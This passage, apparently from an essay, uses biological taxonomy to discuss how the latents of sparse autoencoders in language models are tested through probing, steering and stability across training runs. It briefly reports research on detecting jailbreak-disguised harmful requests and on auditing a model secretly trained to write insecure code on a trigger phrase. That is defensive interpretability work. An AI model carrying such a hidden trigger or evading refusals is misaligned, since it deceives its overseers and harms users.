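The jaw predicts more, although movement seems more important. The comparison also slightly favors movement, because having flippers is almost the same as swimming, so it was hardly a held-out property. Without flippers, the totals are 13, 15 and 22 out of 24.

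If we put each animal in its own group, the score is a perfect 30, but only because each "guess" repeats what we already know about that animal. Splitting a group never lowers W, so a finer classification has an unfair advantage unless we predict the traits of animals we haven't yet examined.

### Which school predicted better

The pheneticists adopted Gilmour's standard and expected groups based on many characters to predict many more. Mayr complained that such groups often failed when taxonomists looked at new characters. Cladists had a reason to expect their groups to do better, since descendants inherit traits from a common ancestor, including traits nobody has studied. In 1979 the cladist James Farris argued that classifications based on ancestry also contain the most information, because they allow the shortest description of the characters. Two years later, F. James Rohlf and Robert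 Sokal reviewed the comparisons and found no acceptable evidence that phylogenetic classifications carry more information than phenetic ones.

The two sides could disagree about the same data because they measured different things. The earlier table of ten characters for the lizard, crocodile and bird gives opposite results under two measures.

| Animals grouped together | Correct guesses out of 30 | Evolutionary changes required |
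|---|---|---|
| Lizard and crocodile | 25 | 13 |
| Crocodile and bird | 23 | 10 |

W favours grouping the lizard with the crocodile, while parsimony favours grouping the crocodile with the bird. The scales, teeth and four legs that the lizard and the crocodile share raise their W but don't affect parsimony. Each measure builds in one school's view of which similarities matter. Neither result is a prediction in Gilmour's sense, because both use the characters that formed the groups.

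Archie (1983), in *Prediction = Parsimony or Partitions?*, looked for a working definition of predictive value and concluded that it has to account for hierarchy. An animal belongs to nested groups, and each supports different predictions. We can predict that a bat has wings because it is a bat, produces milk because it is a mammal, and has a backbone because it is a vertebrate. A score calculated at only one level misses most of these predictions. Archie recommended using predictive value to evaluate classifications but not to choose them. This separation also keeps the test independent, since characters used to choose a classification are no longer held out.

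### The same test for a dictionary

An SAE is trained only on the model's activations, so the texts' labels and the model's later behaviour can serve as held-out properties. Researchers can choose a latent in advance and test whether it predicts such a property, whether increasing its activation changes the output as its description implies, and whether these results hold for a different kind of text.

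The comparison with biology is weaker for the labels than for responses to interventions. A bird has a four-chambered heart regardless of what interests taxonomists, but most of the labels in these tests exist because someone wanted to sort texts that way. The response to an intervention is more like the heart because it depends on the model, although a judge still has to compare the response with a human description.

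### Latents as classifiers

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether a named person plays basketball, to harder ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each question, they applied sparse probing to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods trained on the raw activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

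They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random "yes" text a higher score than a random "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. To avoid rewarding lucky results, they simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on one set of examples and then uses it on another. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the practitioner's options should improve the results on the second set.

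On average, SAE probes didn't help. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. The practitioner did choose SAE probes more often in these conditions, for up to 40 datasets, but the average AUC still didn't improve. The researchers also gave some training texts the wrong label and compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The SAE probe did no better.

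SAE probes also tended to do worse when the texts changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations of the texts. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The latent might still match something the model uses, such as the English wording, but it would be wrong to label it as the concept of a living room.

Kantamneni and colleagues also traced one apparent success to a weak comparison. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest strength anywhere in a text, instead of its strength on the last token. With this method, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

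The best evidence for a real category in this study came from a latent that fires on ungrammatical text. It often disagreed with the labels in a standard collection of sentences, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and rejected a quarter of the original labels. Where they rejected a label, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. We would expect some of this advantage from any classifier that hadn't learned from the faulty labels. The latent and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the probe where the original labels were right.

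### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 from a task closer to safety work. They tried to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks.

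An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fully separate even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted those prompts and did well on similar ones, but were clearly worse on the new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely than a full activation vector to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

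The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because the researchers had already used them to improve the data. A latent for question marks had separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones unusually well, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. After the researchers removed this and other accidental differences, the ordinary probe could no longer use them either. Even so, these results and similar ones from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

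### Losing to a probe or missing real structure

If a supervised probe predicts a property better than a dictionary's categories do, that doesn't prove the categories are wrong. A chemical test for a toxin can identify poisonous mushrooms better than knowing the genus can, but the genus may still predict more about how the mushrooms grow and reproduce. The probe has a similar advantage because it is trained to predict one property.

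A perfect dictionary could therefore do worse than an ordinary probe. Suppose the target is the sum of 200 independent features that vary equally, and the dictionary has an exact latent for each one. A probe that uses 20 latents can explain only 10% of the variation in the target. An ordinary probe can use all 200 features, even though it doesn't identify any of them. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

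Smith and colleagues consider several explanations of this kind. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the SAE correctly did not isolate one. The SAE may instead have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also have represented accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case the sparse probe would be no more likely to select the meaningful ones.

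One of their results helps to separate these explanations. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's complete reconstruction of each activation, so the number of latents no longer limited it. If the SAE had merely divided harmful intent among many latents, this probe should have matched the one trained on the original activations. Its AUC was only 0.0018 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts.

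*Position* points out that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a label than the original activation, so some loss is unsurprising. But the size of the loss on new prompts suggests that this dictionary left out something relevant to harmful intent. That is stronger evidence against the dictionary than its performing worse than a probe, though it doesn't show that the model uses the missing information.

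The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, which discusses the probing study, makes a similar distinction. It says that continuing to work towards more ambitious SAEs is reasonable, but that this is different from believing current ones are great.

### Steering a model with a latent

A latent's effect on the output is a more demanding test, because a direction can be easy to read without influencing anything. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts taken from existing descriptions of SAE latents for two sizes of Gemma 2. To steer the model, they added a latent's direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was.

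The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that only repeats "bridge" scores zero even though it includes the concept. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
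| LoRA, an efficient form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using labelled examples to choose latents greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A direction can therefore predict where a concept occurs but be poor at producing that concept in the model's output. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAEs' weakness to the latents' descriptions, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

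Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that earlier researchers had picked the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that mainly register what is in the input from latents that mainly affect the output. To find the second kind, they multiply a latent's direction by the model's output weights, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then raise the latent while the model continues the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, its value is

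P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is how much raising the latent increases P. One latent fired strongly on the word "primary" but had an output score of only 0.000005. Raising it a little had no effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school". A latent that promoted "hair" scored 0.808, and raising it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In the models studied, early layers contained mostly input latents, and output latents appeared mainly in the last third of the layers. Latents rarely scored high for both roles.

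When Arad and colleagues kept only the latents with output scores of at least 0.1, the AxBench steering score for Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Wu and colleagues reported about 0.6 for LoRA and 1.07 for prompting on this model. They also reported SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which are lower than Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores, so some of the improvement over those earlier results came from other differences in the method.

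The filter also makes the scores harder to compare, because the filtered SAE score leaves out concepts whose latents failed the filter, while the other methods had to handle every concept on the list. In a separate experiment with randomly chosen latents, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The results support the claims that some latents steer well and that a quick test can find them. A fair comparison with LoRA would score both methods on the concepts that remain after filtering and report how many were removed.

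### Can firing patterns predict effects?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a closer connection between what activates a latent and what it does. They labelled latents for Gemma 2 9B by comparing where they fired with the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". Users often leave out tags for secondary topics, but the researchers wanted latents that seldom fire on the wrong posts. They therefore used a version of F1 with a heavier penalty for false alarms:

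F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct firings, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 10% of posts, their settings make w about 111. With that weight, the strict sarcasm latent from the earlier example scores 0.12 and the loose one 0.03, although the loose one has a much higher ordinary F1.

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches for each forum and scored the steering with the AxBench judge. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. The method also filtered the latents by output score, but removing this step made little difference. Labels based only on where latents fired could therefore predict how the latents would affect the output. The researchers developed the method on one layer and seven forums, then added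 another layer and four more forums for the final test, which makes the result more convincing.

This seems to contradict *AxBench*, where choosing latents with labelled examples didn't improve steering. An important difference is that Wu and colleagues needed a latent for each of their 500 concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could discard every tag without a good match. They also chose the intervention strength separately for each latent and used simpler labels. Prompting also did better with these labels than with the older descriptions.

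They suggest that successful steering can confirm a latent's "ground truth" label. This claim may be too strong, because they also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. A large push along a direction can make the model write about baseball even if ordinary activations never move that far. Effects from smaller changes, on texts where the latent already fires, would be better evidence that the model normally uses the latent.

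*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports weaker results for choosing latents by correlation alone. Across several tasks and steering methods, the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Lower-scoring latents whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the same behaviour often worked about as well. The paper suggests that an SAE may split a useful feature into several latents, so choosing only the highest-scoring ones misses part of it.

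### Choosing latents after seeing the outcome

The earlier example of latents that predict clicks on headlines is a case of hypothesis generation, a wider use of SAEs. *Position* counts it among the successes of SAEs and also cites work that aimed to predict a speaker's party from congressional speeches.

The selection step can make useless latents look predictive. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 independent latents, none of which is related to clicks. In a sample of 1,000 headlines, about 500 of them will correlate with clicks at the 5% significance level, and the strongest correlation will be about 0.12. That correlation arose by chance, so we should expect the same latent to have a correlation of zero on another 1,000 headlines.

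The standard solution to this problem is to choose the latents on some of the data and test them on the rest. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends following large-scale hypothesis generation with large-scale hypothesis testing. But testing on new data doesn't remove every false lead. One concept from the dictionary for congressional speeches was "North Dakota or its communities". If it predicted a speaker's party, that could simply reflect which party held the state's few seats, and the prediction would still hold in new speeches from the same people. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by letting researchers name background variables, such as the speaker's state, and select latents that predict the outcome after accounting for them.

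Selection after the fact is less of a problem in auditing, where researchers can often check a discovery directly. Once the latent for question marks had made Smith and colleagues suspicious, they could look at the prompts and see that only one set contained questions. Researchers made a similar check when descriptions from natural language autoencoders suggested faulty training data. Kantamneni and colleagues mention studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier and find misaligned features in a model of human preferences. They add that each study examined one example in detail, with comparisons of varying quality.

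SAEs may not be necessary for such discoveries. In a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.82 that fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end with a space. The researchers found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by looking at which tokens in other texts activated it most. The latent was convenient because tools for describing latents were already set up. The case for using SAEs in auditing would be stronger if they revealed a verified problem that auditors with equal time and ordinary probes had failed to find.

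### One purpose or many

The punctuation latent is a useful predictor but, on this evidence, not a natural category in Gilmour's sense. It helped with one question because of an accident in one dataset. Similarly, a latent for strings of numbers and mathematical notation identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, but this doesn't show that the model represents his presidency as a kind of mathematics.

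Most of these experiments can't distinguish such accidents from natural categories because they choose new latents for each task. A high average score across 113 questions would show that the dictionary as a whole is useful, but each latent might still be good for only one question. Gilmour's criterion requires testing one latent on many questions. Jørgensen and Hansen come closest, since they check the same latent against both the posts that activate it and the text it produces. Comparing the results with those of random dictionaries, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), would show how many correct predictions to expect without any learned categories.

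The criterion can also reject a category that matters. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model to write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears. A latent for that phrase might predict only the insecure code, and only on very rare inputs. It would be highly artificial by Gilmour's standard because it serves a single purpose. But the model would use it, and an auditor would want to find it more than almost any other latent in the dictionary.

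For categories with broader uses, the test could settle some disputes over names. The latent that Templeton and colleagues called "transit infrastructure" might instead represent ways past an obstacle, or it might represent bottlenecks. Each name leads to different predictions about texts that played no part in choosing between them. If "bottlenecks" is right, the latent should fire on text about a queue at a bank's only open counter, and increasing its activation should make a story about a factory more likely to mention a slow machine. The latent should not fire on the bank text if "transit infrastructure" is right, and increasing its activation should add a railway to the factory story.

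## Agreement between independently made classifications

One way to test a category is to check whether it predicts properties that weren't used to form it. Another is to classify everything again with different data or a different method and see whether the same groups appear. If they do, they are probably not artefacts, because two methods with different biases would seldom produce the same false group.

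Suppose half of all candidate groups are real, and a method finds 80% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The probability that a group it finds is real is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If a second method with the same success rates also finds the group, and the two methods err independently, the probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.01), or 98%. If the second method just repeats the first one's results, the probability stays at 89%. Agreement therefore supports a group this strongly only if, when one method mistakenly finds a false group, the other is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake.

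### One insect, two sets of characters

Sokal and Sneath's programme depended on classifications agreeing in this way. They assumed that any large set of characters samples the same genome, so different large sets should give much the same groups. Biologists called this the hypothesis of nonspecificity, as in the title of Farris (1971), *The Hypothesis of Nonspecificity and Taxonomic Congruence*.

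Insects that change form as they grow offer a good test of whether independent classifications agree. A mosquito larva lives in water and an adult flies, so the two stages have almost no visible characters in common, yet they have the same ancestry. Rohlf (1963), in *Congruence of Larval and Adult Classifications in Aedes*, compared groupings of one mosquito genus based on each stage and found that they matched only in part. Researchers usually measure such agreement by calculating the similarity of every pair of species twice, once from larvae and once from adults, and correlating the two sets of numbers.

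Some mismatch would occur even if the hypothesis were true, because each set of characters is a limited sample. As a fairer comparison, Rohlf later proposed repeatedly splitting all the characters into two sets at random and measuring how well the resulting classifications agree. If the larval and adult classifications agree less than those from random sets do, the life stage itself affects the classification.

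A classification based on larvae may have a bias that one based on adults lacks. Some *Aedes* larvae grow in ground pools and others in water-filled tree holes. *From ground pools to treeholes* (Soghigian, Andreadis and Livdahl, 2017) examines convergent evolution of habitat and form in the genus. If unrelated species came to look alike as larvae after moving into tree holes, larval characters would group them together, but adult characters probably wouldn't. A group that appears in both classifications is therefore better supported than one that appears only in the larval one.

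Non-biting midges had two complete classifications. *Reconciling named adults with the more ecologically important immature Chironomidae* (Cranston, Morse and Hardy, 2008) reports that museum workers built one from adults, while ecologists built the other from the young stages that live in water. Biologists more or less reconciled them over about 30 years by analysing larvae, pupae and adults together. Pooling the evidence may well give a better classification, but it removes the independent check, since there are no longer two results to compare.

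The midge specialists also had to work out which larva belonged to which adult. They did this slowly, by rearing single larvae or happening to catch an insect as it changed form. Researchers who compare two SAEs must similarly match the latents of one to those of the other, but they have no equivalent of rearing to confirm a match.

### Surprises from single molecules

Molecular data gave taxonomists evidence that nobody had selected with anatomy in mind. In 1967 Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash built an evolutionary tree of 20 species by estimating how many genetic changes separated their versions of one protein, cytochrome c. The tree largely matched what biologists already believed, but it grouped the turtle with the birds instead of with the rattlesnake, the only other reptile in the data.

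This looked like a mistake, and the same tree did contain one. It showed primates branching off from the other mammals before the kangaroo did, although primates, horses and dogs are more closely related to each other than to kangaroos. The cytochrome c data alone couldn't distinguish the surprising result that was right from the one that was wrong. In 2012 two studies, one of 248 genes and the other of more than 1,000 stretches of DNA, found that the closest living relatives of turtles are birds and crocodiles. Accidents in the history of one protein couldn't have produced the same result in all those other genes.

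Ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that every cell uses to make proteins, led to a bigger change. In 1977 Carl Woese and George Fox cut this molecule into fragments, listed the fragments for each organism and compared the lists with a similarity coefficient:

S = 2N_AB / (N_A + N_B)

Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of RNA bases in the longer fragments of organisms A and B, and N_AB is the number in the fragments they share. Methane-producing microbes looked like ordinary bacteria under a microscope, but their similarity to bacteria was only about 0.1, roughly the same as to plants and animals. Woese and Fox proposed a separate major group, now called the archaea.

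Woese and Fox separated archaea from bacteria using a phenetic calculation on a single molecule, which is weak evidence for so large a claim. The chemistry of the cells made the evidence much stronger. The membranes of archaea contain unusual lipids, and their cell walls lack a substance found in most bacterial walls. A bias in how Woese and Fox cut up or compared RNA could not have caused either difference.

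### What the bootstrap repeats

Taxonomists often have only one set of data. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein introduced a way to estimate how much a tree would vary if they collected another set like it. The method, called the bootstrap, builds a new table of the same size by drawing characters at random from the original. It draws with replacement, so some characters appear several times and others not at all. The taxonomist builds a tree from the new table, then repeats both steps hundreds of times. A group's bootstrap support is the share of these trees that contain it.

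Three of the ten characters in the earlier table (the heart, the eggshell and the care of young) support grouping the crocodile with the bird. Once early reptile fossils are taken into account, the other seven support no grouping. A resampled table will therefore support the group unless it contains none of these three characters. The probability of that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the bootstrap support is 97%.

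Now suppose a taxonomist doesn't know about the early fossils, treats scales as a new trait in the lizard and the crocodile, and records them separately for 12 parts of the body. The table then has 21 characters, of which 12 support grouping the lizard with the crocodile and three support grouping the crocodile with the bird. The incorrect lizard and crocodile group gets bootstrap support of about 99%, more than the correct crocodile and bird group got before.

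The bootstrap treats the 12 scale characters as 12 independent pieces of evidence, and each resampled table carries over the taxonomist's mistake, so high support rules out an accident of sampling but not a systematic error. Felsenstein stated that the method shows which tree we would get by sampling more characters of the same kind, which need not be the true tree.

### Matching two dictionaries

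Two SAEs may learn the same directions but number them differently, so researchers must pair up the latents before measuring agreement. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose one SAE has learned the toy dictionary from earlier, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). A second SAE has learned P = (0.96, 0.28), Q = (0.8, −0.6) and R = (−0.8, 0.6).

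| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| B | −0.35 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| C | −0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Matching each latent in the second SAE with its nearest neighbour in the first overstates their agreement. P and Q both match A, and R matches B, all with a cosine above 0.7, a common threshold, even though nothing in the second SAE resembles C. The one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine pairs A with P, B with R and C with Q. Its average cosine is 0.64, and only two of the three pairs are above the threshold. For real dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching without trying them all.

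A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In a space of 768 dimensions, the width of some small language models, this is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. But two directions 45 degrees apart can respond to noticeably different texts, so a match at this threshold means the directions are similar but not identical.

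### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the small language model Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

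Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of these orphans made sense to a reader. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing with a score of 0.865. The algorithm paired this latent with one that fired on characters inside longer words. On average, latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions, but anyone who trained only the second SAE would not have found the latent for court citations.

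Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, training 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Pythia, because the model and dictionary size were different and the researchers compared only decoder directions.

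Removing stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their firing less often. These damage measurements are averages over ordinary text, however, so a latent that was crucial on a few unusual inputs would have looked unimportant. The unstable latents more often responded to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

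Individual unstable latents seldom reappeared, but the region of activation space they occupied together did. To show how this can happen, the researchers created artificial data from 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. The directions of 80 features were spread through the whole space, and those of the other 20 were confined to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The other 20 were equally real, but their latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions within a plane can rebuild the same points.

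The unstable share of the GPT-2 dictionaries fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When the researchers replaced GPT-2 with an untrained copy, the stable share fell sharply, so the stability must depend partly on what GPT-2 had learned.

### Making SAEs agree

Some researchers treat low agreement as a fault to fix. In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that labels and circuits based on one run have little scientific value if the next run produces different latents. They propose reporting the average absolute cosine similarity between latents from two runs under the best one-to-one matching. They reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M.

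The theoretical case for expecting agreement assumes that each activation combines at most k directions and that no two different combinations of this size give the same activation. With perfect reconstruction and enough varied data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. Real SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, so the theorem explains why agreement is possible but does not guarantee it.

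Song and colleagues also tested their score on artificial data with known features. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, it scored 0.95 against them, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. The researchers explain that with spare latents, different runs can learn different good matches for the same feature. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, because the comparison with the true features counts only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs counts all 160, including any that match no true feature.

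In Pythia-160M, agreement depended heavily on how often a latent fired. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group of latents and 0.96 for the most common. This is a problem for auditing, because a latent for a secret trigger phrase would fire very rarely.

It is also unclear which SAE design produces the most agreement. TopK did better than the standard ReLU design in this study, but Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues both found ReLU more stable. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average. In the GPT-2 experiments, ReLU left almost no unstable latents but captured 83% of the variance, against 89% for TopK at similar sparsity, so a design can evidently increase agreement at the expense of some accuracy.

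Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to get both by tying the dictionary to the data. They sorted the image model DINOv2's activations into 32,000 clusters and fixed the centres of the clusters before training the SAE. Each of the SAE's directions must be a weighted average of these centres plus a small correction:

D = WC + Λ

C holds the centres, W the weights and Λ the corrections, which are limited in size. The average cosine similarity between runs rose from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, while the explained variance hardly changed (89.5% and 89.3%).

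Some of this agreement comes from the design. Runs that use the same centres can differ less, and in the published pseudocode each direction also starts at one of the centres, so two such runs would begin with nearly the same dictionary. A test that doesn't depend on two runs agreeing gives better evidence. In collages of known objects, the new SAEs identified which objects were present with about 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

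Shared starting points may also have affected comparisons of latents across adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Researchers reported good agreement, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection was trained with the same seed, so some latents may have matched before training began.

### Similar scores from different features

Two SAEs can do equally well on standard tests without containing the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often came close to the 500-million-token SAEs on reconstruction and sparse probing, and sometimes beat them on automated interpretability.

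The latents themselves were much less alike. The table shows the results for two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same latent in the 500-million-token SAE, and "shared" means that both cosine similarities were also above 0.7.

| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
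|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Having the same partner is weak evidence that two latents mean the same thing. One latent in a 5-million-token SAE responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and code. Both were number 2782 in their dictionaries, and the numbers also matched in another of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe. Since the numbering is arbitrary, these matches suggest that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, the "same partner" figures partly reflect a common starting point, which makes the low "shared" figures more striking. Comparing two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds would show how much of the remaining difference is due to the amount of data.

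The same study proves that a smaller sample will eventually lead to the same latents as a larger one under certain conditions. These include that the loss has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training gets close to that dictionary. Good test scores don't establish either of these two conditions.

Comparing different language models requires another kind of matching, because a direction in one model's activation space has no meaning in another's. Researchers can run both models on the same texts and pair latents that fire in the same places. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and others that found similar feature spaces across language models. That resembles the GPT-2 result, in which whole regions were more reproducible than single latents. Models from different companies are more independent than two seeds of one SAE, but they still learn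 from much of the same public text.

### Real features that vanish and false ones that return

A real feature can fail an agreement test, as the 20 features in the plane did and the latent for court citations may have. Discarding every latent that appears in only one run would make a dictionary tidier, but it would remove rare categories first. An auditor who finds a suspicious latent in only one of ten SAEs should test what it does in the model before dismissing it as a product of the random seed.

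SAEs trained from different seeds can also agree on a false category. The sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" latent over separate latents for colour and shape, whatever the seed. In an experiment like the one on GPT-2, all 96 SAEs could learn "blue square", and the latent would get a perfect stability score even if no later layer of the model used that category.

Shared text can have a similar effect. If recipes on the web nearly always follow a family anecdote, SAEs for two unrelated models might each have a latent that covers both recipes and anecdotes, even if neither model treats them as one subject. Changing the SAEs' training text would test this latent better than changing the seed.

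Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds but present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition, because others may reconstruct the activations equally well. Agreement between methods that optimise different things would be stronger evidence. Adversarial parameter decomposition, for example, divides a model's weights into parts and isn't optimised to reconstruct its activations. If this method and an SAE both found a unit for "blue", the SAE's reconstruction loss alone couldn't explain the match. But both methods are designed to use few parts at a time, so they could produce the same error on a model that spreads a computation over many parts at once.

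## Errors that more data does not remove

Repeating a measurement removes only the errors that change from one repetition to the next. If someone weighs a parcel a thousand times on a scale that reads two kilograms high, the average will be precise but still two kilograms too high. Statisticians call a method consistent if its estimate converges to the true value as the data accumulate. An inconsistent method converges to a different value, and more data only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

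The "blue square" latent is an error of this kind, because a single combined latent gives a lower loss than the correct pair however much text the SAE is trained on. Biologists found a similar fault in parsimony, the preference for the evolutionary tree with the fewest changes.

### Four species and two long branches

With four species and no outgroup, there are only three possible trees. A pairs with B, C or D, and the remaining two species form the other pair.

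Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, analyzed a case where the true tree pairs A with B and C with D, and a short central branch joins the two pairs. Each character is either 0 or 1, and on each branch it has a fixed probability of ending in a different state from the one it started in. That probability is p on the branches to A and C, which are long because those lineages have changed quickly or for a long time, and q on the central branch and the branches to B and D.

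Most characters don't affect which tree parsimony selects. If all four species have the same state, no tree needs a change, and if one species differs from the rest, every tree needs one. Only characters that split the species two against two affect the result, because they need one change on the tree with the same split and two on each of the others. Parsimony therefore selects the tree whose split occurs most often. The table gives the probabilities for p = 0.4 and q = 0.1.

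| Species that share a state | Tree it supports | Probability | Expected in 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | The true tree | 0.068 | 68 |
| A with C, B with D | The tree that joins the long branches | 0.124 | 124 |
| A with D, B with C | The third tree | 0.052 | 52 |

The data would usually favour the wrong tree. A character supports the true tree if it changes on the central branch and nowhere else, which has a probability of 0.029. Separate changes on both long branches, with no change elsewhere, make A and C look like relatives and have a probability of 0.117. With 100 characters, those supporting the true split would still outnumber those supporting the wrong one about one time in ten. With 1,000 characters, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The bootstrap would not reveal the error, since nearly every resampled table would also favour the wrong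 tree.

Felsenstein's algebra gives the general condition. The probability of the true split minus the probability of the wrong one is

(1 − 2q) (q(1 − q) − p²)

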